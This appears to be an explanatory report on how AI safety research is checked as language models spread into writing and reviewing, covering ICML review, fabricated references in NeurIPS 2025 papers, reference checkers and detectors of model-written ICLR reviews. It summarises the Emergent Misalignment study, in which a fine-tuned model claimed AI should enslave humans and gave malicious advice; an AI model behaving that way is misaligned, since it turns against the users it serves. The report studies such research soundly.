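# Quality control for AI safety research when authors and reviewers both use language models

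## How AI safety research is checked and where language models enter

AI safety research studies how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. One part of it, alignment research, studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers, funders and governments receive its results as claims, for example that a training method makes a system more honest, or that a certain kind of training data makes it hostile. Most people who act on such a claim cannot check it themselves, so they rely on certification, meaning any process by which a field marks a claim as checked, such as peer review, replication or an audit.

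Authors now use language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write papers, and peer reviewers use them to write reviews. AI safety papers go through the same conferences and preprint servers as other machine learning papers, plus a few forums specific to the field, which has no separate certification system. Most measurements of language model use therefore cover machine learning as a whole, and applying them to safety papers is an inference.

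### One paper at a conference

In computer science, conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other fields. They review full papers, and acceptance at a leading conference can count for more than a journal article. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is a safety paper that went through peer review and was presented at ICML in July 2025 as a spotlight poster and a talk. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which it gave users insecure code without warning them. The resulting model misbehaved on topics unrelated to code. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, as well as malicious advice. When the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class, the effect disappeared.

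ICML's 2026 reviewer instructions describe the review process for such a paper. Authors submit by late January. Reviewers bid on papers, the organizers assign them, and the reviewers then have four weeks. Some reviewers are recruited, while others are reciprocal reviewers, who must review because they have submitted a paper. Each reviewer summarizes the paper, discusses its strengths and weaknesses, and rates its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. Soundness matters most for trusting a claim because it covers whether the evidence supports it. The reviewer then recommends a decision on a six-point scale and rates their own confidence from 1 to 5.

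On ICML's confidence scale, only reviewers who choose 5 state that they checked the mathematics and other details carefully, and those who choose 3 state that nobody should assume they did. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study run with the conference's organizers, found an average confidence score just under 3.6. Reviewers must read the body of a paper but may skip the appendices, where safety papers often put their prompts and scoring rules. ICML expects reviewers to judge whether the experiments support the claims but does not ask them to rerun the experiments.

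In late March, authors reply to the reviews in a written rebuttal. Each reviewer may respond once, and the authors may then reply once more, with a limit of 5,000 characters per turn. An area chair oversees this process for a batch of papers, about 14 each in 2026. ICML requires area chairs to secure at least three good reviews per paper, lead the reviewers' discussion, and write a meta-review that justifies a recommendation to accept or reject. They are supposed to weigh the arguments, not merely average the scores. They may have to do this without hearing back from every reviewer, since ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, has remarked that it is not unusual for a reviewer to go silent during the discussion. Senior area chairs and program chairs make the final decisions, which authors receive at the end of April. In 2026 ICML accepted 26.6% of submissions.

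The journal *Nature* later accepted an extended version of the same work (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) and released the referees' reports, so outsiders can see how it was checked. According to the *Peer Review File*, one referee was satisfied after a single revision. Another wanted evidence from subjects other than code, a comparison of the paper's automated scoring with human judgment, some defenses against the effect, and a different name for it. The authors ran a further experiment on the randomness setting of the model's output and added results for a newer model. For evidence from other subjects, they cited follow-up papers by other teams. The referee replied that those results were not in the paper itself, and still had "substantial reservations" about accepting it. The editors judged the work good enough to publish despite those reservations.

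*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) provided a different kind of check by reproducing emergent misalignment under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on models that reason step by step before they answer.

### Other routes to publication

The emergent misalignment work went through most of the available publication routes within a year. Betley and colleagues posted a preprint in February 2025 on arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, where moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. They also had a version in an ICLR workshop, a smaller meeting attached to the main conference, usually with lighter review.

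Discussion of the work then continued on LessWrong, a public forum where much alignment research first appears, often alongside its smaller sister site, the Alignment Forum. Readers there check research by voting and commenting after publication. Under the post *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, one commenter raised the sort of objection a good referee makes, arguing that the misbehavior did not cross subjects freely enough to justify the word "broadly". The reply was that the disagreement was about definitions.

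Whether a post gets such a reader depends partly on luck. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published an influential argument about the limits of reinforcement learning on the Effective Altruism Forum, using numbers inferred from company charts that had no values on their axes. Six months later the post had drawn at least one critique, but nobody had independently reconstructed its calculations, according to The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026). The Unjournal organizes evaluations of research outside journals and was considering evaluating this post, so it has some interest in pointing out the gap.

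AI companies also publish safety claims in technical reports and in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The company chooses the tests and decides what to publish. Outside evaluators sometimes take part, but no independent editor can reject the report.

In April 2026, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues surveyed the weaknesses of all these routes in *An Alignment Journal*. They wrote that traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and often lack familiarity with the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences are faster, but they favor short-term gains in capability over conceptual understanding, and their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated. Workshops filter poorly and don't give authors a formal publication. Preprints, technical reports and forum posts spread very quickly, but all but the most popular lack deep expert review.

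The survey came from the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research, while they were recruiting editors for it. They argued for the journal by giving a bleak account of existing venues, and they offered no measurements. ICML's own reviewers do support the complaint about rushed reviewers. The complaint about capabilities fits less well with the emergent misalignment paper, which improved no benchmark and got a talk at ICML, though one prominent paper is weak evidence about the hundreds that conferences reject.

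### Where models enter

Authors can use language models at every stage, from searching the literature and writing code to drafting the paper and the rebuttal. They can also use them to measure results. Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade how misaligned their models' answers were. One *Nature* referee thought this was reasonable, and the other warned that such judges are biased. The authors replied that they had read the responses themselves and broadly agreed with the grades, apart from some failures. ICML allows authors to use models for research and writing but holds the authors responsible for everything in the paper.

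Kim and colleagues surveyed people who had reviewed for ICML 2026, and 50.5% of 1,311 reviewers said they had used a language model. Among those users, 73.8% had it edit text they had written, 66.5% used it to understand the paper, and 37.5% used it to look into related work. Among reviewers under the looser of the conference's two rules on model use, 40.7% had a model check technical correctness and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. The respondents were volunteers, and an unusually large share had won awards for their reviews, so these figures may not describe all of the conference's reviewers.

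Area chairs use models too. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 had done so, mostly to polish their writing or combine several reviews. ICML's published instructions forbade area chairs from using generative AI at all, but Kim and colleagues wrote that area chairs had received no specific guidance, and some of those surveyed were unsure what the rule was.

Publishers also run automated tools on papers before they reach reviewers. According to the Alignment Journal, Springer Nature used one such tool in 2025 to check nearly half a million manuscripts for problems such as missing ethics declarations.

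How much a language model's involvement matters depends on what it contributes. In polishing, a person has already reached a judgment and the model improves the wording. In assistance, the model supplies some of the substance, such as an explanation of a proof or a possible objection, and the person decides what to keep. Both produce model-assisted text. In full generation, the model produces the whole paper or review, and a person submits it with little change. An extreme case is *Mirror*, an online journal of research on the inner workings of language models, in which language models both carry out the studies and write them up.

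The boundaries are unclear in practice. A reviewer who gives a model six bullet points and gets back a page of argument may think of this as polishing, although the model determined how the points connect and how severe they sound. One respondent to the ICML survey admitted to sometimes changing a final judgment under a model's influence, which an area chair cannot see from the finished review.

### Rising submissions and the first estimates

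Much of the change comes from the growing number of papers. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, an increase of 277%. In 2026 its main-track reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews, roughly five each. Many reviewers who admitted to improper or doubtful use of a model blamed the workload. Kim and colleagues raise the possibility that models are also increasing submissions, since they make papers quicker to produce.

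*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, March 2024) gave an early large-scale estimate of language model use in reviewing. It examined reviews from ICLR 2024, NeurIPS 2023, EMNLP 2023 and CoRL 2023, all written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It estimated a share for the whole collection rather than identifying which reviews a model had written, because tools that classify single documents were unreliable.

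The method starts from two sets of reviews, one that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and one that the researchers generated by giving a model the papers and the conference's reviewing instructions. For each set, they calculated how often each adjective appears in a sentence. They used these frequencies to calculate how probable any new sentence would be if a person wrote it (P) and if a model wrote it (Q). They then treated the new reviews as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, where α is the share of model text, and estimated α as the value that made the observed sentences most probable. They tested the method on mixtures whose true share they knew.

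Adjectives can be used to detect model-written text because models of that period overused certain ones. In the ICLR 2024 reviews, "meticulous" was almost 35 times as likely to occur in a sentence as before, and "commendable" almost ten times. Across the four conferences, the researchers estimated that models had substantially modified, beyond spelling and light edits, between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews. The estimate was 10.6% for ICLR and 16.9% for EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant sign of such changes. Because the percentages refer to sentences, they don't show what share of reviews models wrote.

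The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews with low stated confidence, and among reviewers who did not answer the authors' rebuttals. These are correlations, and a lack of time may lead a reviewer both to use a model and to skip the discussion.

Later figures for model use in reviews are much higher. In a sample from ICML 2026, a text detector (a classifier that judges from wording alone) labeled 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers whose reviewers were not allowed to use models at all, and 37.0% for the other papers. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the detector judged whole reviews and counted mixed ones as not human-written, and detectors make mistakes.

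### Why use on both sides matters

Peer review assumes that authors have judged their own claims before submitting them, and that reviewers then judge those claims independently. Language models can weaken both assumptions, because an author can now use one to write a fluent, detailed argument without thinking it through, and a reviewer can use one to write an equally fluent and detailed review without thinking the argument through either.

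An invented example shows how checks lose independence when authors and reviewers use the same model. Suppose a hundred papers each contain one serious error, and their authors use a model that finds sixty of the errors. They fix those, and forty flawed papers go out for review. A reviewer who also catches 60% of errors, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would find 24 of the forty. A reviewer who relies on the same model would find few or none, since it already missed all forty. Adding two more reviewers who use that model would hardly help.

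Evidence that this happens in real peer review is so far indirect. Liang and colleagues found that reviews were more similar in content where the estimated share of model-written text was higher, but similar reviews don't necessarily contain the same mistakes. Some ICML reviewers feared that perspectives would narrow, and one predicted that authors would use models to write papers that pass model reviews.

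There is also a case for using language models in review, because human reviewers miss a great deal. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted error, while GPT-4 could detect some such errors. A reviewer who reads the paper and then consults a model may well do better than either alone, but the danger is that reviewers will use the model instead of reading the paper.

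In some safety papers, a language model also grades the experiments, as GPT-4o did for Betley and colleagues. The paper's evidence, its prose and its review can then all depend on similar systems. A *Nature* referee for their paper asked for GPT-4o's grades to be compared with human judgment.

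## Fabricated and padded references in accepted papers: NeurIPS 2025

References let readers check a claim against its source. Language models often get them wrong because they generate plausible names, titles and page numbers instead of copying them from a record. A fabricated reference, which many researchers call a hallucinated citation, points to a work that does not exist. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models across 40 areas of computer science and found that the share of fabricated references ranged from 14% for the best model to 95% for the worst. Fabricated references are among the easiest model errors to count in published papers because anyone can look for the cited work.

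### The GPTZero scan

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is, with ICML and ICLR, one of the leading machine learning conferences. In 2025 its main track received 21,575 submissions and accepted about a quarter of them, each after at least three reviews. In January 2026 the Canadian company GPTZero reported that it had scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers and confirmed 100 fabricated references. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, contains the full list, which covers 51 papers. The heading above the list gives 53, and most later accounts repeat that figure. Either number is about 1.1% of the papers scanned.

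GPTZero sells the tool it used, and its report ends with a pitch to authors, reviewers and conference organizers. ICLR had already hired the company to check submissions, according to *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026). So the company gains from finding many fakes. But it published every reference with a note on what was wrong, so outsiders can check the list.

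GPTZero's tool searches the web and academic databases for each reference's title, authors, venue and link, and flags any reference it can't find or can only partly match. A member of the company's machine learning team then checked each flagged reference by hand. GPTZero estimates that the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed references. It says the rate of false alarms is higher, because many archival and unpublished works have no online record.

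Besides references to nonexistent works, GPTZero counts those that blend several real sources, have invented authors or links, or cite real papers with details a model seems to have altered, for instance by guessing a first name from an initial. It excludes spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors a person could plausibly make. One entry on the list cites a real paper but drops two of its authors, adds another and names the wrong conference. A count of nonexistent works alone would be below 100.

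Four papers account for 28 of the 100 fabricated references, and one of those four has 13. The other 47 papers have one or two each.

Judging by their titles, two of the 51 papers are clearly about safety. One is about reducing toxic output from language models, and the other is about malicious images that hijack AI agents. A broader count that includes papers on privacy, memorized text, AI-generated video and impersonation in video calls gives six. None appears to be about alignment in the narrow sense of keeping a system to its intended goals. These counts do not give a rate for safety papers, because GPTZero did not report how many of the 4,841 papers were about safety.

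### Whether a wrong reference undermines a paper

In a statement that Goldman printed in full, the NeurIPS board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". It suggested that authors may have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked for an entry in BibTeX, the standard file format for references. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, mocked the reply. GPTZero pointed out that under the conference's own policy, fabricated references are grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance.

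The board's explanation is plausible for at least some of the cases. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three leading models each paper's title and lead author for 931 real papers and asked for BibTeX entries. Even with web search, the models got every field right in only 50.9% of entries. They did much worse on recent papers than on famous ones. Some entries had a single wrong field, while others had the wrong author, title and venue, as though the model had substituted another paper.

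A reference can look wholly invented even when the researchers citing it had a real paper in mind. After one reference appeared on GPTZero's list, the researchers who had cited it said that an error had occurred in generating the entry, and supplied the reference they had meant. The intended work shares only its first author with the published entry. The title, other authors and preprint number differ.

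Still, somebody pasted that entry into a paper without comparing it with the source. This seems to be common. *GhostCite* includes a survey of 97 researchers, 41.5% of whom copied BibTeX entries without checking them, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University.

There is also some evidence that fabricated references go along with other faults. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. The moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, yet by August 2025 the estimated rate of nonexistent references in the rejected manuscripts was 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. This correlation among preprints may not hold among papers that NeurIPS accepted.

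The board is right that a bad reference does not refute an experiment. How much it weakens a safety claim depends largely on what the reference is for. Suppose a paper fine-tunes a model and measures how often it lies. An invented reference in the survey of earlier work does not affect the measurement, but if the paper cites a nonexistent study to show that its test for lying is valid, part of its evidence is missing.

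### How a reference checker works

Programs such as RefChecker, an open-source tool by Mark Russinovich, start by extracting the reference list from the PDF and splitting each entry into title, authors, venue, year and identifiers. Many false alarms arise at this step, when a program cuts off a title or merges two entries. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 939 references in AI survey papers that an automated check had failed to trace. It attributed 78.5% of the failures to parsing errors and 16.4% to broken links, and only 5.1% of the references appeared to cite works that did not exist.

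The program then looks up each entry in catalogs of scholarly work, including Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and the ACL Anthology, according to the tool's documentation (Russinovich, *RefChecker*). A reference gets closer inspection if none of the catalogs contains it, if its identifier leads to a different paper, or, when it has three or more authors, if fewer than 60% of them match. A one-year error in the publication year alone does not trigger closer inspection.

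Next, a language model searches the web for each suspicious reference. It has to find a page devoted to the work, because a mention in another paper's reference list could repeat the error. If the model finds a likely source, the program compares the reference with it again. It then rates the reference as likely, unlikely or uncertain to be fabricated.

The last step is to check by hand. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) used a simpler pipeline with no language model that left about five to ten references per paper for a person to examine. They compared each reference with its closest match, searched the web, opened the cited volume at the cited pages, and checked earlier versions of preprints.

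Skipping the manual step would lead to many false accusations. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 good references but missed 15 problematic ones. The test was small, and it counted wrong details as well as suspected fabrication, so it overstates how often RefChecker would label a genuine work fake.

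Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. If p is the share of references that are fabricated, D the share of fakes the checker catches and F the share of genuine references it wrongly flags, then the proportion of flags that are correct is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a range of models on 1,119 references, some genuine and some fabricated. Claude Opus 4.7, working without search, caught 90.6% of the fakes (D) and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the genuine references (F). If 2% of references are fake, which the paper considers realistic, the model would catch about 18 of the 20 fakes in a batch of 1,000 and wrongly flag about 151 genuine references, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. At 0.39%, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, about one flag in 44 would be correct.

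GPT-5.1 with database access caught 97% of the fakes but also flagged 48% of the genuine references, because it tended to treat a work missing from one database as nonexistent. Many models also flagged papers that had appeared after their training data ended. A rule-based program that passed only its uncertain cases to a model did best, catching 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagging fewer than 4% of the genuine references. However, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed the program alongside the test and describe its score as an upper bound.

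Checkers also miss fakes, especially those that closely resemble a real paper. In the HALLMARK test, the hardest fakes for almost every model to catch had a title that differed from a real one by a word or two, or a real title with another paper's authors. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested its own checker on GPTZero's 100 references, and the checker passed six as genuine. Many of the fake titles were close to real ones, and the author lists usually showed that they were fake. Because every reference in this test was fake, the test doesn't measure how often the checker flags genuine references.

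A fake can also get into the databases that checkers rely on. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent paper on jailbreaking, the practice of prompting a model into ignoring its safety training. More than one published paper had cited it. Bienz and colleagues traced another reference to an unfinished text with empty figures, which someone had uploaded to the networking site ResearchGate on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline.

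### Why the RefChecker audit found more

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used RefChecker to check the final versions of papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the computer security conference USENIX Security. It found that about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers had at least two likely fabricated references. GPTZero's figure of about one in a hundred includes papers with only one. On its list, 29 papers have two or more, or 0.6% of those scanned, so the RefChecker audit found a rate about eight times as high by the same measure.

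RefChecker's definition is narrower than GPTZero's, so the definitions do not explain this. Russinovich and colleagues counted only nonexistent works and references with substantially wrong author lists. They ignored minor variations in names, whereas GPTZero counted a guessed first name as a sign of fabrication.

Differences in method also explain part of the gap between the two counts. GPTZero published only references that a person had confirmed, and it described them as a minimum. Its report mentions hundreds of fabricated references but lists 100. The RefChecker figure counts references that an automated pipeline rated as likely fakes, so it can include cases that GPTZero missed or never confirmed, along with some false alarms.

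Even a low rate of false alarms could produce a figure like this. Suppose every paper has 50 references, all genuine, and a checker wrongly flags 0.7% of them as fake, at random. About one paper in twenty would then appear to contain two or more fakes. The RefChecker result holds up only if the tool's rate of false "likely" verdicts is well below 0.7%.

Russinovich and colleagues also found that the rate had risen at several conferences since the release of ChatGPT, which a constant error rate in the checking would not produce. But databases take time to add new papers, so checkers may make more mistakes on recent reference lists, which could explain part of the increase. GPTZero's 1% is best treated as a lower bound. The 5% may be closer to the true rate, but it is less certain. Checking a random sample of the flagged references by hand would narrow the range. Scanning every paper NeurIPS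 accepted in 2025 would cost a little over $200 at the four cents per paper that Russinovich and colleagues report for one conference.

### Other conferences and the wider literature

Sakai and colleagues studied three language processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They extracted about 740,000 references from 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025, including workshop papers, and kept the references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue. They compared the titles with several databases and found 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious reference. After checking these by hand, they confirmed fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, 3.7% of papers had fabricated references. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers skipped most references to other venues and gave authors the benefit of the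 doubt.

Papers with more flagged references were more likely to contain a confirmed fake. Only 5% of papers with one flag contained one, compared with 61% of those with four and all of those with nine or more. Organizers could use the number of flags to decide which papers to examine first, but checking only papers with many flags would miss most of the affected papers, since two thirds of them had only one or two.

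In this study, "Safety and Alignment in LLMs", a new subject area at EMNLP 2025, was among the areas with a higher proportion of affected papers. Sakai and colleagues speculate that qualified reviewers may be hard to find for new topics. The figures for single areas rest on small numbers of papers, but they suggest that safety research is no less affected than the rest of the field.

Zhao and colleagues studied 111 million references from 2.5 million papers across science, on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They measured the share of references whose titles matched no known work, treated the share from before language models as the normal error rate, and attributed the later excess to fabrication. This method estimates how many references are fake without identifying which ones. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly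 social science and law. They extended the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 nonexistent references for 2025.

Most of the increase came from papers with a few bad references among many good ones, not from a small number of papers full of them. Existing checks caught few of the bad references. An estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the untraceable references remained.

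The excess method assumes that nothing else made references harder to trace after 2022. Smaller studies with manual checks support the conclusion. Bienz and colleagues compared papers from four high-performance computing conferences before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no references in the 2021 papers whose titles were missing from the place cited, but found 38 in the 2025 papers, spread over 13 of 353 papers. The 38 include reworded titles of real papers and works they could not find anywhere. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers mentioned using it for references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most of its suspicious cases were ordinary irregularities, but it also found 30 fabricated references in 14 computing education papers, all from 2025 and 2026.

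Badalova and Mayr report that ACL's final checks in 2026 found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers. ICLR and arXiv have introduced penalties for such references, and Agents4Science, a conference for papers with AI authors, has tried automated reference checks.

### Why reviewers missed the fakes

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts GPTZero's 100 references by what was wrong with them. Ansari found that 66 had no overlap with any real work and 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with an invented title. In four, the main problem was a working identifier that led to a different paper. Two contained unfilled placeholders, and one had a plausible but nonexistent title and little else wrong with it.

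One of the four with a misleading identifier cites a 2021 preprint called "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks". The title is in the style of the period and suits the language model paper that cites it. Some of the five listed authors share names with well-known researchers. The arXiv number is valid but leads to a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reviewer who clicked on it would notice the mismatch only by comparing the page with the reference.

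Ansari argues that fake references escape notice by passing several quick checks at once, and stresses that all 100 references combined more than one kind of failure. But Ansari did all the coding alone and gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category, which largely guaranteed that result. The study also had no information about what the reviewers did.

A simpler explanation is that nobody was reading the reference lists closely, and the cruder fakes make this likely. One published reference lists its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and two others begin with "Firstname Lastname". Anyone who read those lines would have noticed they were fake. The NeurIPS board says it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, but a reviewer with several papers and a few weeks has good reason to spend the time on the experiments. Acceptance at NeurIPS in 2025 was therefore no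 evidence that anyone had checked a paper's references.

### Citation padding

Authors can also pad a paper with real references that are irrelevant or do not support the text. Suppose a safety paper states that probes of a model's internal activity reliably detect deception, and cites a real study that tested one small model on one kind of lie. Every checker described above would pass the reference because its title, authors and link are correct, but the claim has much less support than readers would assume.

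*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* also counts citations as hallucinated when the sources exist but do not support the claims attributed to them. The large audits check only whether a cited work exists and whether its details are right, so there is no rate of padding for NeurIPS 2025 to compare with GPTZero's 1%.

Zhao and colleagues call unsupporting references more prevalent than nonexistent ones and harder to detect, but they did not measure them. Their closest evidence is that in papers with untraceable references, the genuine references also tended to be by more prolific and more highly cited authors than the references in comparable papers. The fabricated references lean the same way, so a language model may have suggested many of the genuine ones. This does not show that the genuine references were irrelevant, because famous papers are often the right ones to cite.

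Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder than checking whether the source exists. A program has to work out which claim the reference is meant to back, obtain the full text, find the relevant passage and judge whether it is strong enough. Paywalls can block access to the text, and the final judgment may need an expert. If a language model makes that judgment, it may miss the same problems as the model that suggested the reference. Irrelevant references are even harder to detect, because many follow a vague statement that a topic has received attention, which leaves almost nothing to test. Zhao and colleagues list several attempts, including BibAgent, which uses AI agents to look for miscitations, but they describe reliable methods as still under development.

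Padding may become more important as fabrication declines. Bienz and colleagues expect wholly invented references to disappear as models improve. They tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce one and failed, though it still got authors and identifiers wrong. Zhao and colleagues, however, saw no sign of fabrication levelling off in their data, which end in 2025. If Bienz and colleagues are right, readers will lose a warning sign, because an invented reference shows that the authors did not open the source. One genuine reference in the high-performance computing papers had a link ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds, although the authors had disclosed using AI only for grammar. Checking that the reference exists would not reveal a problem, and only someone who read the source could tell whether it belonged there.

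## Model-written reviews and text detectors: ICLR 2026

Unlike references, peer reviews can't be checked against a catalog, so estimates of how many are written by language models rely mostly on the reviews' wording. ICLR has become the main test case because it publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

When the reviews for ICLR 2026 appeared in November 2025, authors began sharing ones they believed a model had written. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects several examples. One reviewer complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because the model had failed to read the figures. Another insisted that information was missing when the paper included it, and the authors withdrew the paper. A third pasted in the model's answer without removing its opening remarks.

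Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that language models had written some of the reviews he received. He offered a bounty on social media to anyone who would scan the whole conference for model-written text. Pangram Labs, a company that sells a text detector, took up the offer.

### The Pangram scan

Pangram scanned 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that the company's detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully model-written and detected at least some model use in over half of the reviews.

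Authors seem to have relied on models less than reviewers did. The detector classed about 1% of papers as fully model-written, 9% as more than half model-written, and 61% as mostly human-written. The share of model-written papers may be slightly low because ICLR had already removed some fully model-written submissions. Plagiarism Today suggests that workload explains the difference, since authors choose to write papers and set their own schedule, whereas reviewers each had two weeks to review five papers.

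Each ICLR paper received about four reviews. If the fully model-written reviews had been spread randomly across papers, about 61% of papers would have had at least one and about 20% would have had two or more. Emi gave no breakdown by subject, and nobody else appears to have worked out the rate for safety papers. The calculation would be fairly easy, because Pangram put its results online and ICLR lists each paper's subject area and has a subject area that includes alignment and safety.

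Fully model-written reviews scored papers about 4.4 on average, compared with 4.1 for human-written reviews. Emi attributes the difference to sycophancy and infers that reviewers were letting models judge the papers as well as write the text. But the comparison does not adjust for paper quality, so the papers with model-written reviews may have been better. Some earlier analyses had also found model-written reviews to be harsher.

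Pangram has a commercial interest in these results, and Emi's post ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. Outsiders can inspect the individual results, as they can with GPTZero's list of references, but they can't settle a disputed case by looking anything up.

### How the detector works

Pangram's basic detector is a neural network trained on pairs of texts. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company makes these pairs. Pangram starts with a pool of about 28 million human-written documents, all from 2021 or earlier. For each document it selects, a language model writes a "mirror", a new text that closely matches the original's content. Because both texts cover the same subject, the network has to learn how human and model writing differ.

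The two texts in most pairs are easy to tell apart, so the network soon stops learning from them. Pangram then runs the partly trained network on more human documents and finds the ones the network misclassifies as model text. It adds these documents and their mirrors to the training set and trains the network again. This step mainly reduces false positives.

For the ICLR reviews, Pangram used a newer detector that estimates how heavily a model has edited a text. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, had models edit human-written texts using 303 different instructions, some asking only for corrections and others for substantial rewriting. They then measured how far each edited text y had moved from its original x:

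Δ(x, y) = 1 − sim(x, y),

where sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1. One version compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. Another counts the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the original. EditLens learns to predict Δ from the edited text alone, because in practice nobody else has the original.

EditLens uses cut-off points to turn the resulting score into a label. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) examined a version that labelled text human-written below 0.16, model-written above 0.63, and edited in between. On its developers' own test, EditLens gave about 90% of texts the right label. Word choice is one clue, and the 2026 study found that "notably" appeared 27 times as often in model-edited text as in human text.

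The detector's score measures how much of the review's text a model wrote, not who judged the paper. A reviewer who studies a paper for a day and then has a model write up six objections may get the same score as one who never opened it.

### The 2022 reviews as a control

The published version of EditLens was trained on shopping reviews, stories, news and web articles, not on peer reviews. Peer reviews are formal and repetitive, so a detector trained on other kinds of writing might mistake human-written ones for model text. To test this, Pangram ran EditLens on the reviews for ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Of more than 10,000 reviews, it labeled none as fully model-written and 12 as model-edited to some degree.

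The detector made no such errors in 10,000 reviews, so it probably mistakes fewer than 0.03% of unassisted reviews for fully model-written ones. Unassisted reviews therefore account for almost none of the 21%. Emi acknowledges that the detector's training data included some older conference papers, but doesn't say whether it included any of the reviews, so the true error rate could be somewhat higher.

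Pangram also did best in an outside audit. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), from the University of Chicago, compared four detectors, three of them commercial. According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, only Pangram had errors low enough for policy use when tested on text from all four language models. The researchers expected detectors' performance to change as models and evasion tools improved, and recommended regular audits.

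However, the control leaves out the hardest cases, which are reviews polished with a language model, because the 2021 reviews predate ChatGPT. ICLR explicitly accepted this use in 2026.

### Polished reviews and expanded notes

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on these mixed cases in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had several models produce new reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. This gave them 50,156 reviews, including the originals.

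For the fully model-written reviews, a model received only the paper and the reviewing guidelines. For an intermediate version, it received the main points of a human review and expanded them, on average from 163 words to 679. For the polished version, it received only the human review and was told to improve the grammar, flow and clarity without changing the content.

Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on these reviews. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial products trained on examples. LogLikelihood, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are free programs that estimate how predictable a text is to a language model, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. The table gives the share of reviews that each of three detectors labeled as model-written. The first three rows come from the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

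| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given only the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
| Model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Person wrote it, model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Person wrote it alone | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

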